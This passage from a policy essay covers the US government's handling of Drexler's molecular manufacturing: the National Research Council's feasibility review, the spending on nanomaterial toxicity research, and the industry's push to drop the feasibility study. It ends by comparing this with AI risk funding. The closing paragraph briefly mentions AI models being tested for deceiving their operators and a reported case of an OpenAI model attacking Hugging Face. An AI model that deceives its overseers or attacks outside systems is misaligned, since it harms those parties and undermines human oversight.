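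Congress had asked the committee whether self-assembly is feasible, which was easy to answer. The committee also considered whether complex objects could be manufactured from molecules. Simple self-assembly can't make them because it has no way of correcting errors. If each part has a 0.1 percent chance of joining wrongly, an object with 55 parts, about the number of proteins in a bacterial ribosome, will be perfect about 95 percent of the time. An object with 10,000 parts will be perfect about once in 22,000 attempts. A useful factory would therefore need some way to control and check each step, which is what Drexler proposed.

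The National Research Council's committee found that Drexler's factory designs used accepted science but that nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas. It concluded that no one could yet predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such factories, and compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket. It advised the government to fund researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. The committee did not agree with Smalley that assemblers were impossible, but it also found no research plan that an agency could fund.

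### Where the risk money went

The agencies planned to spend $38.5 million on environmental, health and safety research in the 2006 fiscal year, according to the National Research Council. That was about 3.5 percent of the roughly $1.1 billion a year the government spent on nanotechnology research. None of the safety projects the committee described was about self-replicating machines.

In March 2006 the Environmental Protection Agency, with NSF and the federal institute for workplace safety, awarded 14 grants worth $5 million for research on the health and environmental effects of manufactured nanomaterials. By then the agency had spent over $22 million on ways to use nanotechnology to clean up or protect the environment. A reader who searched its grants for "nanotechnology" and "environment" would have found both kinds and could easily have overestimated the amount of research on risk.

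Social research received less funding. In 2005 NSF awarded a combined total of about $11 million over five years to two centres for nanotechnology in society, at Arizona State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara. David Guston, who had applied the principal-agent model to science policy, led the Arizona centre.

Two teams independently put carbon nanotubes, tiny tubes of carbon atoms, into the lungs of mice and rats and found harmful effects that ordinary soot-like particles did not have. Some of the nanotubes came from Rice, where Smalley studied them. Campaigners wanted much more of this toxicity research. Environmental Defense asked for $100 million a year, and in 2008 the scientist Andrew Maynard asked Congress to spend at least a tenth of the nanotechnology budget on it (Maynard (2008)).

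### Weak evidence or a threatened budget

The evidence for grey goo was weak, which is a good reason not to spend much on defences against it. No one had built a self-replicating machine of this kind or had a tested way to build one, and no one has built one since. Nanotubes, by contrast, were already on sale and could be tested on animals, so a toxicologist with a small grant could learn something within a year.

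But weak evidence doesn't explain why the industry wanted to remove the feasibility study. The study was designed to find the missing evidence, and it would have cost very little next to the $3.7 billion that the act authorised over four years. Drexler had asked for this kind of independent review, which would also have given critics who were sure he was wrong a chance to prove it.

Their best reply is that an official study makes an idea respectable, and that the National Academies can't examine every dramatic claim that lacks an experiment. That would be more persuasive if Congress had applied the same standard to the benefits, but politicians were willing to speculate when it helped the budget. NSF had estimated that the market for nanotechnology would reach $1 trillion by 2015, and members of Congress repeated the figure in the House debate. The New Atlantis reports that Michael Burgess,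 a Republican, even looked forward to "an age of self-replication".

There is also direct evidence of concern about money. Baum, who was reporting on both sides, wrote that Smalley believed talk of dangers threatened public support for the field. Officials and companies also remembered nuclear power and genetically modified crops, where public opposition had been expensive. *Clash of nanotech titans* (2003) argues that government and business accepted Smalley's view because it was convenient, without carefully studying the science. By the reasoning about blame in the first section, a scandal would have damaged the reputation of the whole programme, so even a small chance of one outweighed the value of a study.

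Each explanation therefore seems right for a different decision. The weak evidence for replicators is enough to explain why agencies funded toxicology instead. The fear of bad publicity better explains why Congress stopped asking whether Drexler's machines were possible. There is less evidence for this second point, which rests on an admission reported second-hand and on Modzelewski's remarks.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

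In both nanotechnology and AI, the government changed how key terms were used. Once agencies had applied "nanotechnology" to materials science, Drexler began calling his own goal "molecular manufacturing" to avoid confusion, and Congress then replaced that phrase as well. Researchers who worry about superintelligence have had the same problem since the president began using that word for all AI. Funders in both fields also preferred harms they could measure, and critics dismissed the larger danger as science fiction.

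Nanotechnology depended on government money more than AI does. Mike Honda, who cosponsored the House bill, argued that the federal government was one of the few investors prepared to wait for nanotechnology to mature. A public scare therefore threatened the field's main source of funding. AI companies raise most of their money privately, so officials who fund research on AI risk are much less likely to endanger the industry by discussing that risk.

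AI also differs from nanotechnology in who gives the warnings. Drexler and Joy, who warned about nanotechnology, did not run the laboratories or firms that made the products, and the field's best-known chemist and the companies' own association denied the extreme danger. In AI, the heads of leading companies signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. They may have mixed motives, since a warning can make a product sound powerful or invite rules that small competitors can't afford. Even so, a programme officer defending a grant on loss of control can quote the people who build the systems, which nobody at NSF could do for grey goo in 2003.

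Above all, the AI systems exist, whereas Drexler could only model his machines on a computer. Researchers can now test whether a real model deceives its operators, and OpenAI's rogue model attacked Hugging Face. In 2006 the National Academies' committee applied the standard that funders should pay for work that can produce experimental demonstrations, and research on misalignment now meets it. Going from such incidents to human extinction is still an extrapolation, as Drexler's argument was, but AI researchers can start from behaviour they have seen.
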